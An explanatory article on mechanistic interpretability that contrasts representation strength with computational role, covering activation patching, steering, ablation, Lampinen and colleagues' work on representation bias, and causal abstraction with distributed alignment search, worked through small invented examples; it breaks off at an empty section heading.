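# Telling the effect of a feature from the effect of bias when intervening on neural network representations

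## Features, representation strength and three ways to intervene

Intervening on a neural network's representations means changing a trained network's internal activity while it runs and recording what happens to its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use such experiments to test whether a network relies on a particular piece of information. Recording the activity on many inputs without changing it can reveal patterns that vary with the information, but it cannot show that the network uses them, because such patterns may have no effect on the output. Interventions give better evidence of what a network uses, but a network with altered activity is not quite the system under study, and its behaviour may change for reasons that have little to do with the information the researcher had in mind.

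English verb agreement is a convenient test case. "The keys near the cabinet" takes *are*, and "The key near the cabinet" takes *is*. According to *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), the verb's form depends only on the subject, so a noun between the two, like *cabinet*, makes no difference.

### Activity, features and readouts

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list from the old ones. The list at one layer and word position is called the activity there. It is a vector $h$, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) examines a version of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, in which each vector has 768 entries.

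A feature is a property of the input. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines it as the result $f(I)$ of applying some function $f$ to the input $I$. For subject number, $f(I)=1$ if the subject is plural and $f(I)=0$ if it is singular. This definition does not depend on whether or how the network encodes the value.

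The simplest way for later stages to recover the value is a linear readout: multiply each entry of $h$ by a weight, add up the products (the dot product $w \cdot h$), and add a constant $c$. Suppose the result is the network's score for *are* minus its score for *is*. Researchers call these scores logits, and the gap between them is the logit difference:

$$\mathrm{LD} = w \cdot h + c$$

A positive value means *are* and a negative value means *is*. A real network usually applies many nonlinear steps between $h$ and the verb, so researchers often fit their own readout, called a linear probe, to test whether the value can be read linearly from $h$.

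The computational role of a feature is what it contributes to the output once the network has computed its value. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of a network with two outputs, one for whether a sentence contains the word "cake" and one for whether it is grammatical. Grammaticality is much harder to compute, but once the network has computed both features, each sets one output, so they have the same role. Lampinen and colleagues exclude difficulty from a feature's role as a convention, and grant that it would also be reasonable to include it.

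### Representation strength

Two features with the same role can still take up very different amounts of a layer's activity. Representation strength puts a number on this: it is the share of the variance in the activity that the feature's value predicts. Write $\phi(I)$ for the activity on input $I$ after subtracting the mean activity over all inputs. Linear regression finds the weights $W$ that best predict $\phi(I)$ from the feature's value, centred in the same way, and the strength is one minus the leftover variance over the total variance:

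$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I) - W f(I)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I)\rVert^2}$$

The regression predicts the activity from the feature, so $R_f^2$ measures how much of the activity the feature predicts. A probe instead predicts the feature from the activity.

An invented layer with two units and four inputs illustrates the formula. Suppose the network has two outputs, one for the grammatical number of the subject and one for the grammatical number of the noun after *near*.

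| Input | Activity | Mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| The key near the cabinet | (0, 0) | (−3, −1) |
| The keys near the cabinet | (6, 0) | (3, −1) |
| The key near the cabinets | (0, 2) | (−3, 1) |
| The keys near the cabinets | (6, 2) | (3, 1) |

Every vector in the last column has squared length $9+1=10$, so the total variance is 10. If we know only the subject's number, the best prediction is (−3, 0) for singular and (3, 0) for plural. This leaves a squared error of 1, from the second unit, so $R^2 = 1 - 1/10 = 0.9$. If we know only the other noun's number, the squared error is 9 and $R^2 = 1 - 9/10 = 0.1$.

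Both features can still be read perfectly, since the readout $h_1 - 3$ gets the subject right on all four inputs and $h_2 - 1$ does the same for the other noun. The features play equal roles but differ in strength by a factor of nine. Lampinen and colleagues also found this kind of imbalance in trained networks. Doubling the second unit's activity and halving the weight applied to it would leave every output unchanged but raise the other noun's share to 4/13, about 31%.

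Lampinen and colleagues fitted the regression on one set of inputs and scored it on another, so the score can fall slightly below zero when the predictions are useless. They also made the features in their datasets statistically independent. If two features were correlated, the same variance would count towards both.

$R^2$ involves no intervention. Removing the output for the second noun would leave that noun's number with no role in the example, but its strength would still be 0.1.

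### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching takes activity that the network produced on one input and writes it over the activity on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure: choose two similar prompts that differ in one respect, run the first and save its activity, run the second while overwriting a chosen part with the saved values, and compare the outputs. With $h_t$ for the activity on the target sentence, $h_s$ for the activity on the source sentence, and $P$ for a matrix that keeps the chosen part of a vector and sets the rest to zero, the altered activity is

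$$\hat h = (1-P)\,h_t + P\,h_s$$

Here 1 stands for the identity matrix. Patching the first unit from "The keys near the cabinet" into "The key near the cabinet" turns (0, 0) into (6, 0), and the logit difference $h_1-3$ goes from −3 to +3, so the verb changes to *are*. The two sentences differ only in the subject's number, so the experiment holds everything else fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that it can only locate activity that deals with this difference. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural network*s, describe a more general form that changes coordinates before the swap. The best-known case is distributed alignment search, which learns those coordinates from data.

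Steering adds a fixed vector to the activity. The usual choice is a difference vector, the mean activity when the feature is present minus the mean activity when it is absent, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$\hat h = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \mu_{\text{plural}} - \mu_{\text{singular}}$$

In the example, $v = (6,1)-(0,1) = (6,0)$. At $\alpha = 1$, steering has exactly the same effect as the patch, because each plural sentence differs from its singular twin by the same vector. In real data, this difference varies more from pair to pair. The mean of the paired differences always equals the difference of the means, but it may not represent the individual differences well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) derives the equality and illustrates the favourable case, in which the two classes form distinct clusters and the mean does represent the individual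 differences well.

The choice of $\alpha$ also matters. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a model that takes images and text, using the difference between frightening and neutral scenes. At the layers in question, the difference vectors had lengths of 33 to 59, while the activity had lengths of roughly 244 to 391. Scaling the push to the length of the activity would have made it about seven times larger than any contrast in the data. The authors expected this to produce degenerate text, so they used the length of the difference vector as their unit.

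Ablation removes a component or direction by setting it to a reference value $r$:

$$\hat h = (1-P)\,h + P\,r$$

The reference value may be zero, the component's mean over some set of inputs, its value on a randomly drawn input (resampling), or a constant optimised to do the least damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the standard objection to zero, that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. Mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the reference inputs, which *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts as an advantage. In the example, they would keep anything common to all four sentences, such as the fact that they are in English.

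Hao and Linzen used one formula both to erase subject number in BERT and to reverse it. They trained linear probes to find a few directions $b_j$ that separate singular from plural subjects, measured how far the activity extends along each ($\lambda_j = h \cdot b_j$), and subtracted a multiple of that:

$$\hat h = h - \alpha \sum_j \lambda_j b_j$$

With $\alpha=1$ the coordinates become zero, which is zero ablation along those directions. With $\alpha=2$ they change sign. Before the intervention, BERT chose correctly between *is* and *are* in 91.7% of cases. After an intervention with $\alpha=5$ at the eighth layer and all word positions, it chose wrongly in 84.6%. A network with no access to number should be wrong about 50% of the time, so this is a large reversal and not just a loss of information. However, $\alpha=5$ turns each $\lambda_j$ into $-4\lambda_j$. If the opposite number is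 at $-\lambda_j$, as the method requires, the intervention went four times as far past zero as necessary. Hao and Linzen report that smaller values gave qualitatively similar but weaker effects.

Because interventions can overshoot in this way, we need the concept of a natural distribution, the set of internal states that a network produces on ordinary inputs without intervention. In the invented layer, this set has four points. Steering with $\alpha = 5$ moves (0, 0) to (30, 0), and mean ablation of the first unit produces (3, 0), neither of which is in the set. Grant and colleagues argue that some departures from the natural distribution are harmless because later layers are unaffected by changes in those directions, while others activate parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

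### What "bias" can mean

Researchers in this field use the word for three different things, and an argument about one does not apply to the others.

Representation bias is a difference in strength between features that have the same computational role, like the 0.9 and 0.1 above. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask whether "bias" is a fair name, since the differences in strength come from real differences between the features and have real consequences, such as how large a push it takes to change the output. They reply that the name matters less than the inferences people draw from representations. Many common analyses use variance as a proxy for importance, so their results will be skewed towards the strong features whatever the cause is called.

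A constant offset is something else. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, start from the observation that the activity of language models does not scatter around zero; it sits off to one side, in a consistent direction. They split the activity on input $i$ into three parts,

$$x_i = a_i v + b + e_i,$$

where $v$ is the direction of the behaviour of interest, $a_i$ its amount, $e_i$ noise, and $b$ a "bias vector" that is the same for every input. (Programmers also call the constant $c$ in a readout a bias, in much the same sense.) The offset can swamp everything else. When Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the activity of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories and looked up which words each average pointed to, all three gave the same list, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After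 they subtracted the mean over general training text, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

Subtracting one class mean from another cancels $b$, and the formula for $R^2$ removes the mean first, so $b$ affects neither difference vectors nor $R^2$. It does affect zero ablation and sign reversal. In the invented layer, which has an offset of (3, 1), reversing the sign of the first unit changes its value for a plural subject from 6 to −6, whereas its value for singular subjects is 0.

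The intervention can also introduce an effect of its own, called an artefact. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a component's value can worsen a network's performance. Deletion removes the information that the original value carried. Spoofing inserts information through the new value, so that later layers respond as they would to a different input, or in a way they never did to any training input.

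Setting the first unit of the invented layer to zero removes all information about the subject's number, as an ablation should. But zero is also the unit's value for a singular subject, so the network outputs *is* for every sentence with full confidence. Setting the unit to its mean, 3, removes the same information but gives a logit difference of 0, so the network favors neither verb. Any extra damage from zero ablation on the plural sentences therefore comes only from the replacement value. In this example, zero ablation keeps the layer inside its natural distribution while mean ablation moves it outside, so a natural-looking state does not rule out spoofing.

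In all three kinds of intervention, a change in output doesn't by itself show that the feature caused it. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, use the ordinary criterion, which counts an intervention as successful if the sign of the logit difference afterwards matches the source sentence. On "The key near the cabinet", the patch, the push with $\alpha=1$ and the push with $\alpha=5$ all pass. With two units and a known readout, we can check what produced *are*. With 768 entries per word and several layers still to come, the word *are* is nearly all the evidence we have, and it would look the same whether the network had used the plural value as it does for ordinary plural subjects or had reached the verb through some pathway that only the altered activity triggered.

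## The view that representation strength is a poor guide to computation

Researchers who intervene on a network usually choose to change something that stands out in its activity. This treats variance as a proxy for importance, and Lampinen and colleagues argue that the proxy is poor enough to distort our picture of a network. Their evidence comes from networks that compute two features equally well and use them in the same way, even though one feature accounts for about ten times as much of the variance as the other.

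### Two features learned equally well

The main experiment, which Lampinen and colleagues published in 2024, uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the units below it and applies a simple nonlinear function. The input is a list of zeros and ones. (The main text gives its length as 32, an appendix as 64.) Five of these inputs matter, and the rest are noise that the network must learn to ignore. Four hidden layers follow, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and then two outputs:

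$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The easy feature copies one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of its four inputs are on. Flipping any one of the four changes its value, so knowing only three doesn't help predict it. But both features are binary outputs that the network computes linearly from its last hidden layer, so they have the same computational role there.

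Lampinen and colleagues trained ten such networks until they answered both questions perfectly on new inputs. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature around 5%. In the main runs, they copied the easy feature across four inputs to match the number of inputs the hard feature depends on, but using a single copy made the gap only slightly smaller.

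The networks mastered the easy feature almost at once, which is unsurprising because a linear probe could already recover it from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Oddly, the easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, even though the networks' answers about it did not change during that time. It grew most while accuracy on the *hard* feature was improving fastest.

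The same imbalance appears in single units. Lampinen and colleagues examined only one network unit by unit. The units that ended up carrying the most information about the hard feature had mostly begun as strong carriers of the easy one, and the easy feature still accounted for more of their activity. A researcher who labelled each unit by the feature that drives it most would label nearly all of them "easy". A plot of the layer along its two directions of greatest variance shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard feature.

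Pushing the activity along the hard feature's difference vector flipped the network's answers to the hard question and did not change the easy answers, so the feature's 5% is not just a by-product. But the two linear readouts can depend on at most two directions in the layer's 64-dimensional space, so the activity can vary in the other 62 without changing either output.

### Learning order, and the several ways to compute XOR

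Networks tend to learn simple features first, so the easy feature may explain more variance only because it was learned earlier. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, and only then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but the easy feature overtook it soon after being added.

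The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which leave different traces in the activity. The smallest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. One way to get it is to check that at least one input is on (OR) and that they are not both on (NAND). Another is to look for "X without Y" and "Y without X" separately. Suppose a layer has two units for the job:

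| X | Y | XOR | Units for OR and NAND | Units for "X without Y" and "Y without X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

In both versions the answer is the sum of the two units, minus 1 in the OR and NAND version. But the OR and NAND units give the same pair of outputs for the second and third rows, while the other two units give the same pair for the first and fourth. Each version therefore distinguishes two rows that the other does not, so no formula, linear or not, can convert one into the other. By contrast, all the natural ways of representing an easy feature are the same up to a linear transformation.

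The extra distinctions account for some of the variance. Suppose we add a third unit that copies an easy input, and each input is on half the time. The easy unit has a variance of 1/4 and the two XOR units have 3/8 between them, so the total is 5/8. The easy feature explains 40% of that. The value of XOR explains only 20%, because two-thirds of the variance in its two units comes from differences between inputs that share the same answer. X and Y together fully determine those two units, so they explain 60%. These shares are the same for either version of the circuit.

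Lampinen and colleagues applied this idea to their trained networks. The hard feature depends on four inputs, so they gave each of the 16 possible input patterns its own label and measured how much of the activity the labels predict. Any function of the four inputs is linear in these labels, so the regression captures every way of computing the hard feature that does not mix in other inputs. Even by this measure, the gap remained large when the networks had learned both features together, but it vanished, and in some cases slightly reversed, when they had learned the hard feature first. Explaining the gap therefore requires both causes.

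How much the second cause explains is somewhat uncertain, because the pattern labels also explain variance that doesn't affect the output. In the XOR layer, the answer depends only on the sum of the two units, but the difference between them accounts for two-thirds of their variance. Lampinen and colleagues also found that in an untrained network with random weights, the hard feature's input patterns explain more variance than the easy feature does. Some of the variance that the labels explain in a trained network may therefore be left over from its initial weights. The analysis shows which labels explain the variance, but not that the network uses it.

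### Other influences, and the exceptions

How strongly a network represents a feature depends on how common the feature is, as well as how difficult. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than the common ones of equal difficulty, though the networks computed all four perfectly. They attribute this to common features receiving more updates in training, so that the network learns them earlier. But some of the gap follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature is present with probability $p$ and shifts the activity by a distance $d$, it contributes a variance of $p(1-p)d^2$. That is $0.25\,d^2$ at 50% and $0.09\,d^2$ at 10%, so the rare feature would contribute about a third as much variance even if both features shifted the activity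 by the same distance.

They also trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to read a sequence and output a series of judgements about it. Features that came earlier in the output sequence generally explained more variance. On English sentences generated from a small grammar, the identity of a noun explained much more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. The number of possible answers seems to matter here, because the network needs a separate output score for each noun but only two for grammatical number. The roles of these two features are therefore less clearly equal than the roles of the features in the MLP.

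The direction of the bias can change within a single network. In transformers that classified strings of nested brackets, the type of the first bracket dominated the representation near the output. The maximum nesting depth, a much less superficial property, dominated at the end of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the string.

Two exceptions go against the main result more directly. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour was the easiest feature to learn and the strongest in the activity. In ResNets, which have shortcut connections that carry activity past some layers, shape was the strongest, although colour was still learned first and shape last. Shape's advantage shrank when each feature had only two possible labels, and colour and texture became stronger than shape when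 the images contained two other objects that the network had to ignore. This pattern seems hard to predict from the features alone.

The other exception comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units. Without it, every optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) gave the usual large gap in the MLPs. With moderate dropout, MLPs trained with Adam, one of the most common optimisers, ended up slightly biased towards the hard feature, but only at the very end of training. Networks that had reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the hard feature were still biased towards the easy one, and transformers trained on the letter sequences kept their usual biases with dropout. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect large models, which rarely train to full convergence on everything, to look more like the earlier stages. This is a reasonable guess, though it extrapolates from small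 networks.

The exceptions do little to support the assumption that strength indicates importance. If the easy feature were always stronger by the same factor, we could correct for the difference. But the size and even the direction of the difference depend on shortcut connections, dropout and the contents of the background, so a strength of 5% is difficult to interpret without knowing much about how the network was built and trained.

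### Comparing networks by their representations

The problem gets worse when researchers compare two systems. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists developed to compare brains with models, measures how far apart each pair of inputs is in each system's activity, then correlates the two lists of distances. Because it never compares individual units, it works on systems that have only the inputs in common.

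Distances, however, depend on variance. In the invented layer of the previous section, changing the subject's number moves the activity by 6, and changing the other noun's number moves it by 2. The squared distance between two sentences is therefore 36 if their subjects differ in number, plus 4 if their other nouns do. A simpler network that computes only the subject's number does exactly half of what the layer does, and so does one that computes only the other noun's number. But over many sentences of each of the four kinds, the first network's squared distances correlate with the layer's at $36/\sqrt{36^2+4^2} \approx 0.99$, and the second network's at $4/\sqrt{36^2+4^2} \approx 0.11$.

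The same thing happens in trained networks. Lampinen and colleagues compared MLPs that computed both an easy and a hard feature with MLPs that computed only one of them. The two-feature networks looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones. The hard-only networks did not look much like each other, although they had learned the same function from the same inputs. Networks that computed several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks that computed easy features of the same inputs. The 2024 experiments gave qualitatively similar results when Euclidean distance was replaced with cosine distance, which ignores vector length.

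Neuroscientists often take the accuracy with which one person's brain activity predicts another's as the most any model could achieve, and call it the noise ceiling. But if two brains compute a feature in ways that are not linearly equivalent, as with the two XOR circuits, neither brain's activity will predict the other's version of the feature, and researchers will count a real part of the computation as noise. A model could then reach the ceiling without computing that feature. It is not known whether brains have biases of this kind. Lampinen and colleagues point out that brains probably learn by different rules from artificial networks and face different pressures, such as the need to save energy.

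### How far representation and function can come apart

The MLP experiments show what training happened to produce. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out what is possible at all, for a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so an input $x$ produces the hidden activity $h = W_1 x$ and the output $W_2 W_1 x$. Pick any invertible matrix $Q$ and change the weights to

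$$W_1 \to Q W_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2 Q^{-1}$$

The two changes cancel, so the hidden activity becomes $Qh$ but the output stays the same for every input. The doubling and halving in the invented layer was a simple case of this. $Q$ can also rescale and mix the units in any invertible way, and input directions irrelevant to the task allow the hidden activity to vary further.

Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom this is with a network that places items in a hierarchy of categories. They chose its weights so that the items' hidden activity, when plotted, forms the outline of an elephant, and the network still solves the task perfectly. They call such representations task-agnostic, because their similarity structure depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. When they compared pairs of such networks by predicting one hidden layer from the other, the accuracy of the prediction depended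 mainly on the type of solution and only a little on whether the two networks computed the same function.

Not all solutions are this arbitrary. If the network also keeps its hidden activity and output weights as small as possible, the training data fix all the distances between inputs in the hidden layer, and only rotations and reflections remain free. Braun and colleagues asked what could push a network towards these task-specific solutions. Good performance on new data does not, and nor does robustness to noise in the input. Input noise adds an error proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$, which involves only the product of the weights, so $Q$ drops out. Noise in the weights themselves is different. It adds an error that grows with

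$$\lVert W_1 X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2,$$

where $X$ contains all the training inputs. Doubling a unit's activity raises the first term and halving its output weight lowers the second, so there is one best balance, and a network that must tolerate noisy weights has to find it.

In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues study, a difference in representation strength would be informative if the network had two independent outputs of equal size and used the solution that best tolerates noisy weights, because that solution gives each output the same share of the hidden variance. Braun and colleagues also note that ordinary training tends towards small-norm solutions, though their proofs do not depend on how a network acquired its weights. This tendency was not enough to equalise features in the deeper, nonlinear MLPs of Lampinen and colleagues, where ordinary training left a tenfold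 gap.

Nonlinear networks have similar freedom, though nobody can yet describe all of it. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activity on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image. More simply, one can add a hidden unit with arbitrary input weights and output weights of zero, which can have any amount of variance without affecting the network's output.

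Homomorphic encryption, which Lampinen and colleagues discuss as a thought experiment, is an extreme case of the separation between representation and computation. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Whoever holds the key can decrypt the result and get the same answer as if the computer had worked on the plain numbers. Every intermediate state contains the information the system needs, but in a form designed to be unreadable without the key. A probe, a plot or RSA would find nothing useful, even if the system were doing simple arithmetic. This proves that computation does not require readable representations, but it is no evidence that trained networks encrypt anything. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the technique is too slow for many practical purposes, which may hint at why learned systems tend towards simpler formats.

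### Larger models

In a network trained on photographs or ordinary text, researchers cannot assign two features the same role in advance, so tests on such networks are less strict.

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) extracted 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50, a standard image classifier. A feature was counted as complex if linear probes could recover it only from late layers. By this measure, colours such as those of sky and sea were simple, while whiskers and insect legs were complex. Complex features tended to appear later in training (correlation close to 0.5) and contributed less to the classifier's decisions. This greater reliance on simple features was absent after the first pass through the training data but clear by the ninetieth.

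Researchers often cite this study as support for the MLP results, and its findings on learning order do fit them. Its findings on importance may also count against the view that strength is a poor guide to computation. The network could rely on any of the features, and it relied more on the simple ones. If simple features also tend to be strong, then strength and importance would go together in this network, and a researcher who used one as a proxy for the other would often be right. The importance measure also depends on strength. Fel and colleagues multiply a feature's value by the effect of a small change in it, so features with large values score higher.

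Work on language models separates representation strength from computation more clearly, though it studies directions in the activity rather than named features. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, examined six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two of the 768 dimensions carry 90% of the variance. Fixing those two at their average values made practically no difference to the model's predictions on a sample passage. Quemy also pushed the activity a small, fixed distance in various directions and measured how much the next-word predictions changed, in nats (zero means no change). The average change was 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for eight directions selected for their influence on the output.

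The pushing experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because a push of fixed length covers less of the natural range along a high-variance direction. In the invented layer, a push of 1 is a sixth of the distance between singular and plural for the subject and half of it for the other noun, so the stronger feature would seem to have less effect even though both do the same job. The removal experiment avoids this problem because it removes the entire natural range. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the two dominant directions in GPT-2's final layer do very little.

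But this is not true of every model. In the final layers of Pythia-70m and the three Qwen models, the variance is spread over many directions, and Quemy found that ranking directions by variance selected roughly the same ones as ranking them by their effect on the output. The Qwen models do have a similar bottleneck in a middle layer, where a single direction carries more than 90% of the variance, but Pythia has none at any layer. The mismatch between variance and function therefore seems to depend on the architecture and the layer. The evidence comes from one single-author preprint that used mostly one collection of texts.

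*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) confirms the concentration in GPT-2, where two dimensions hold 90% of the variance after the third block of layers. In Mistral, a larger model, the 128 directions with the most variance in a middle layer overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that correlate best with a much later layer. This overlap figure does not depend on the paper's explanation, which is harder to accept. The paper defines a dimension's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, and reports that sensitivity is about the same for all 768 dimensions of GPT-2. If so, importance should be as concentrated as variance, but the paper concludes that importance is spread broadly.

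### Whether "bias" is the right word

One objection to this view is that differences in strength reflect real differences between the features. The main experiment gives this objection a clear basis, because computing the parity of four inputs requires intermediate steps that copying an input doesn't, and the activity reflects those steps. According to this objection, the networks represent what they compute quite faithfully, and the mistake was to call the two features equivalent. Calling them equivalent does depend on leaving difficulty out of a feature's role, but Lampinen and colleagues said in 2024 that a different convention would not fundamentally change their results.

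Differences in strength also affect what new classifiers learn from a network's representations, even if strength may be a poor guide to what the network itself computes. In one of the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues fitted new classifiers to the hidden activity of trained MLPs, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

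Lampinen and colleagues reply that the inferences matter more than the name, and the two-feature network supports this. Someone who studies that network through its main directions of variance, or through RSA, will conclude that it computes the easy feature and little else. That conclusion is wrong whatever we call the property that led to it.

This answer seems right, but the complaint is also stronger against some of the results than others. It is strongest against the second cause. If a network needs several intermediate values to compute XOR, the variance they take up is part of how it computes XOR, and "bias" is a strange name for that. The complaint has almost no force against learning order. A network trained on the hard feature first and the easy one second computes the same two functions as a network trained on both at once, with the same perfect accuracy, but it represents the features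 with different strengths. The features are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference in strength.

Even so, the view is more modest than the word "bias" may suggest. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that strong features are unimportant. In their MLPs, the strong feature is one of the two things the network computes, and the two-feature networks resemble the easy-only ones partly because they share a computation. A researcher who follows the variance risks giving an incomplete account. Ignoring variance altogether would be no better, because most dimensions of the activity have no influence on behaviour and we would have no way to tell them from the ones that do.

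Researchers also cannot simply subtract the bias. In the MLPs, Lampinen and colleagues closed the gap by retraining the network in a different order and by labelling every pattern of the four relevant inputs. They could do this because they had chosen both features themselves, whereas a researcher studying a language model is still trying to find out what the features are.

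## The view that interventions can settle what a network computes

If variance is a poor guide to what a network uses, researchers can instead change the suspected representation, hold the rest of the activity fixed, and see whether the output changes as predicted. If it does, the result can't be a mere correlation, because the researchers changed the representation themselves.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives this idea a philosophical basis. It argues that claiming a system runs a certain algorithm partly means claiming what the system would do if its intermediate values were different. Two algorithms can give the same output for every input but respond differently when someone changes an intermediate value, so an intervention can distinguish them even though their ordinary behaviour is identical.

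The theory of causal abstraction makes this view precise. It starts with a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then make the matching intervention on the algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use the theory as a common language for activation patching, steering, concept erasure and several other methods.

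### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher runs the algorithm on a source input and records the value of one intermediate variable, then runs it on a target input with the variable set to that value to get a predicted output. The researcher then runs the network on the target input, replacing the activations thought to represent the variable with those from the source input, and checks whether the output matches the prediction.

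Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND. The algorithm stores its two inputs as $v_1$ and $v_2$ and answers "true" if both are 1. The network has two hidden units and answers "true" if its output $O$ is positive:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2, \qquad O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

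The network gets all four inputs right. To test whether $h_1$ plays the role of $v_1$, we use (0, 1) as the target and (1, 1) as the source. The algorithm takes $v_1 = 1$ from the source, keeps $v_2 = 1$ from the target and predicts "true". But $h_1$ is 0.60 on the source and $h_2$ is 0.94 on the target, so $O = -0.26$ and the network outputs "false", contrary to the prediction.

But the network does keep the two inputs apart, just not in separate units. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each unit contains a mixture of both inputs. Rotating the hidden activity back gives the coordinates $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$. If we swap $y_1$ and then reapply the 20-degree rotation, the hidden activity becomes (0.60, 1.28). Now $O = 0.08$, and the answer is "true", as predicted.

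### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. With $R$ for the rotation and $P$ for the matrix that keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable under test, the patched state is

$$\hat h = R^{-1}\big[(1-P)\,R\,h_t + P\,R\,h_s\big]$$

Without the rotation, this is ordinary activation patching. The search then goes as follows:

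1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates to assign to each variable.
2. Draw many pairs of target and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the correct answer $y_{s\to t}$ after each swap.
3. Make the swap in the network with the current $R$, and measure how much probability the network gives to that answer.
4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to raise this probability, leaving the network's own weights frozen.

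The training objective is the usual cross-entropy loss, summed over the pairs:

$$\min_R \; \sum_{t,s} -\log p\big(y_{s\to t} \mid \hat h\big)$$

Researchers originally chose the number of coordinates by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that learns this number along with the rotation.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. A score of 100% means the algorithm is a perfect abstraction of the network on the tested swaps.

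The AND network has 16 combinations of target and source. Swapping $y_1$ gives the predicted answer on all 16, and swapping $h_1$ does so on 15, or 94%. The 94% overstates how well swapping $h_1$ works, because only four of the 16 swaps should change the answer, so leaving the network alone would already score 75%. Swapping $h_1$ gets three of those four right.

### What DAS has found

In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair first and then compares the results. In a first layer of 16 units, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for this algorithm. The best result from a brute-force search over groups of units was 60%. An alternative algorithm, which stores only the identity of the first object, stayed close to the 50% expected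 from guessing, so the test can reject a hypothesis. (The scores are the best of three runs, measured on the swaps used for training.)

A subspace that passes the test for "these two objects match" might contain the match itself, or it might contain the two objects, which a later layer then compares. IIA alone can't distinguish these cases, because swapping the subspace would have the same effect in both. So Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation to find the first object's identity inside the subspace. It scored 51%, which suggests that the network had computed the match.

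The same check gave the opposite result in BERT, which Geiger and colleagues had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for whether the first word entails the second, but the second rotation recovered the identity of the word with an IIA of up to 98%. They concluded that what looked like a representation of entailment was a "data structure" containing the two words. A subspace can therefore have a perfect IIA for a variable the network has not yet computed, because it holds the information needed to compute it.

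### Driving a model with brain activity

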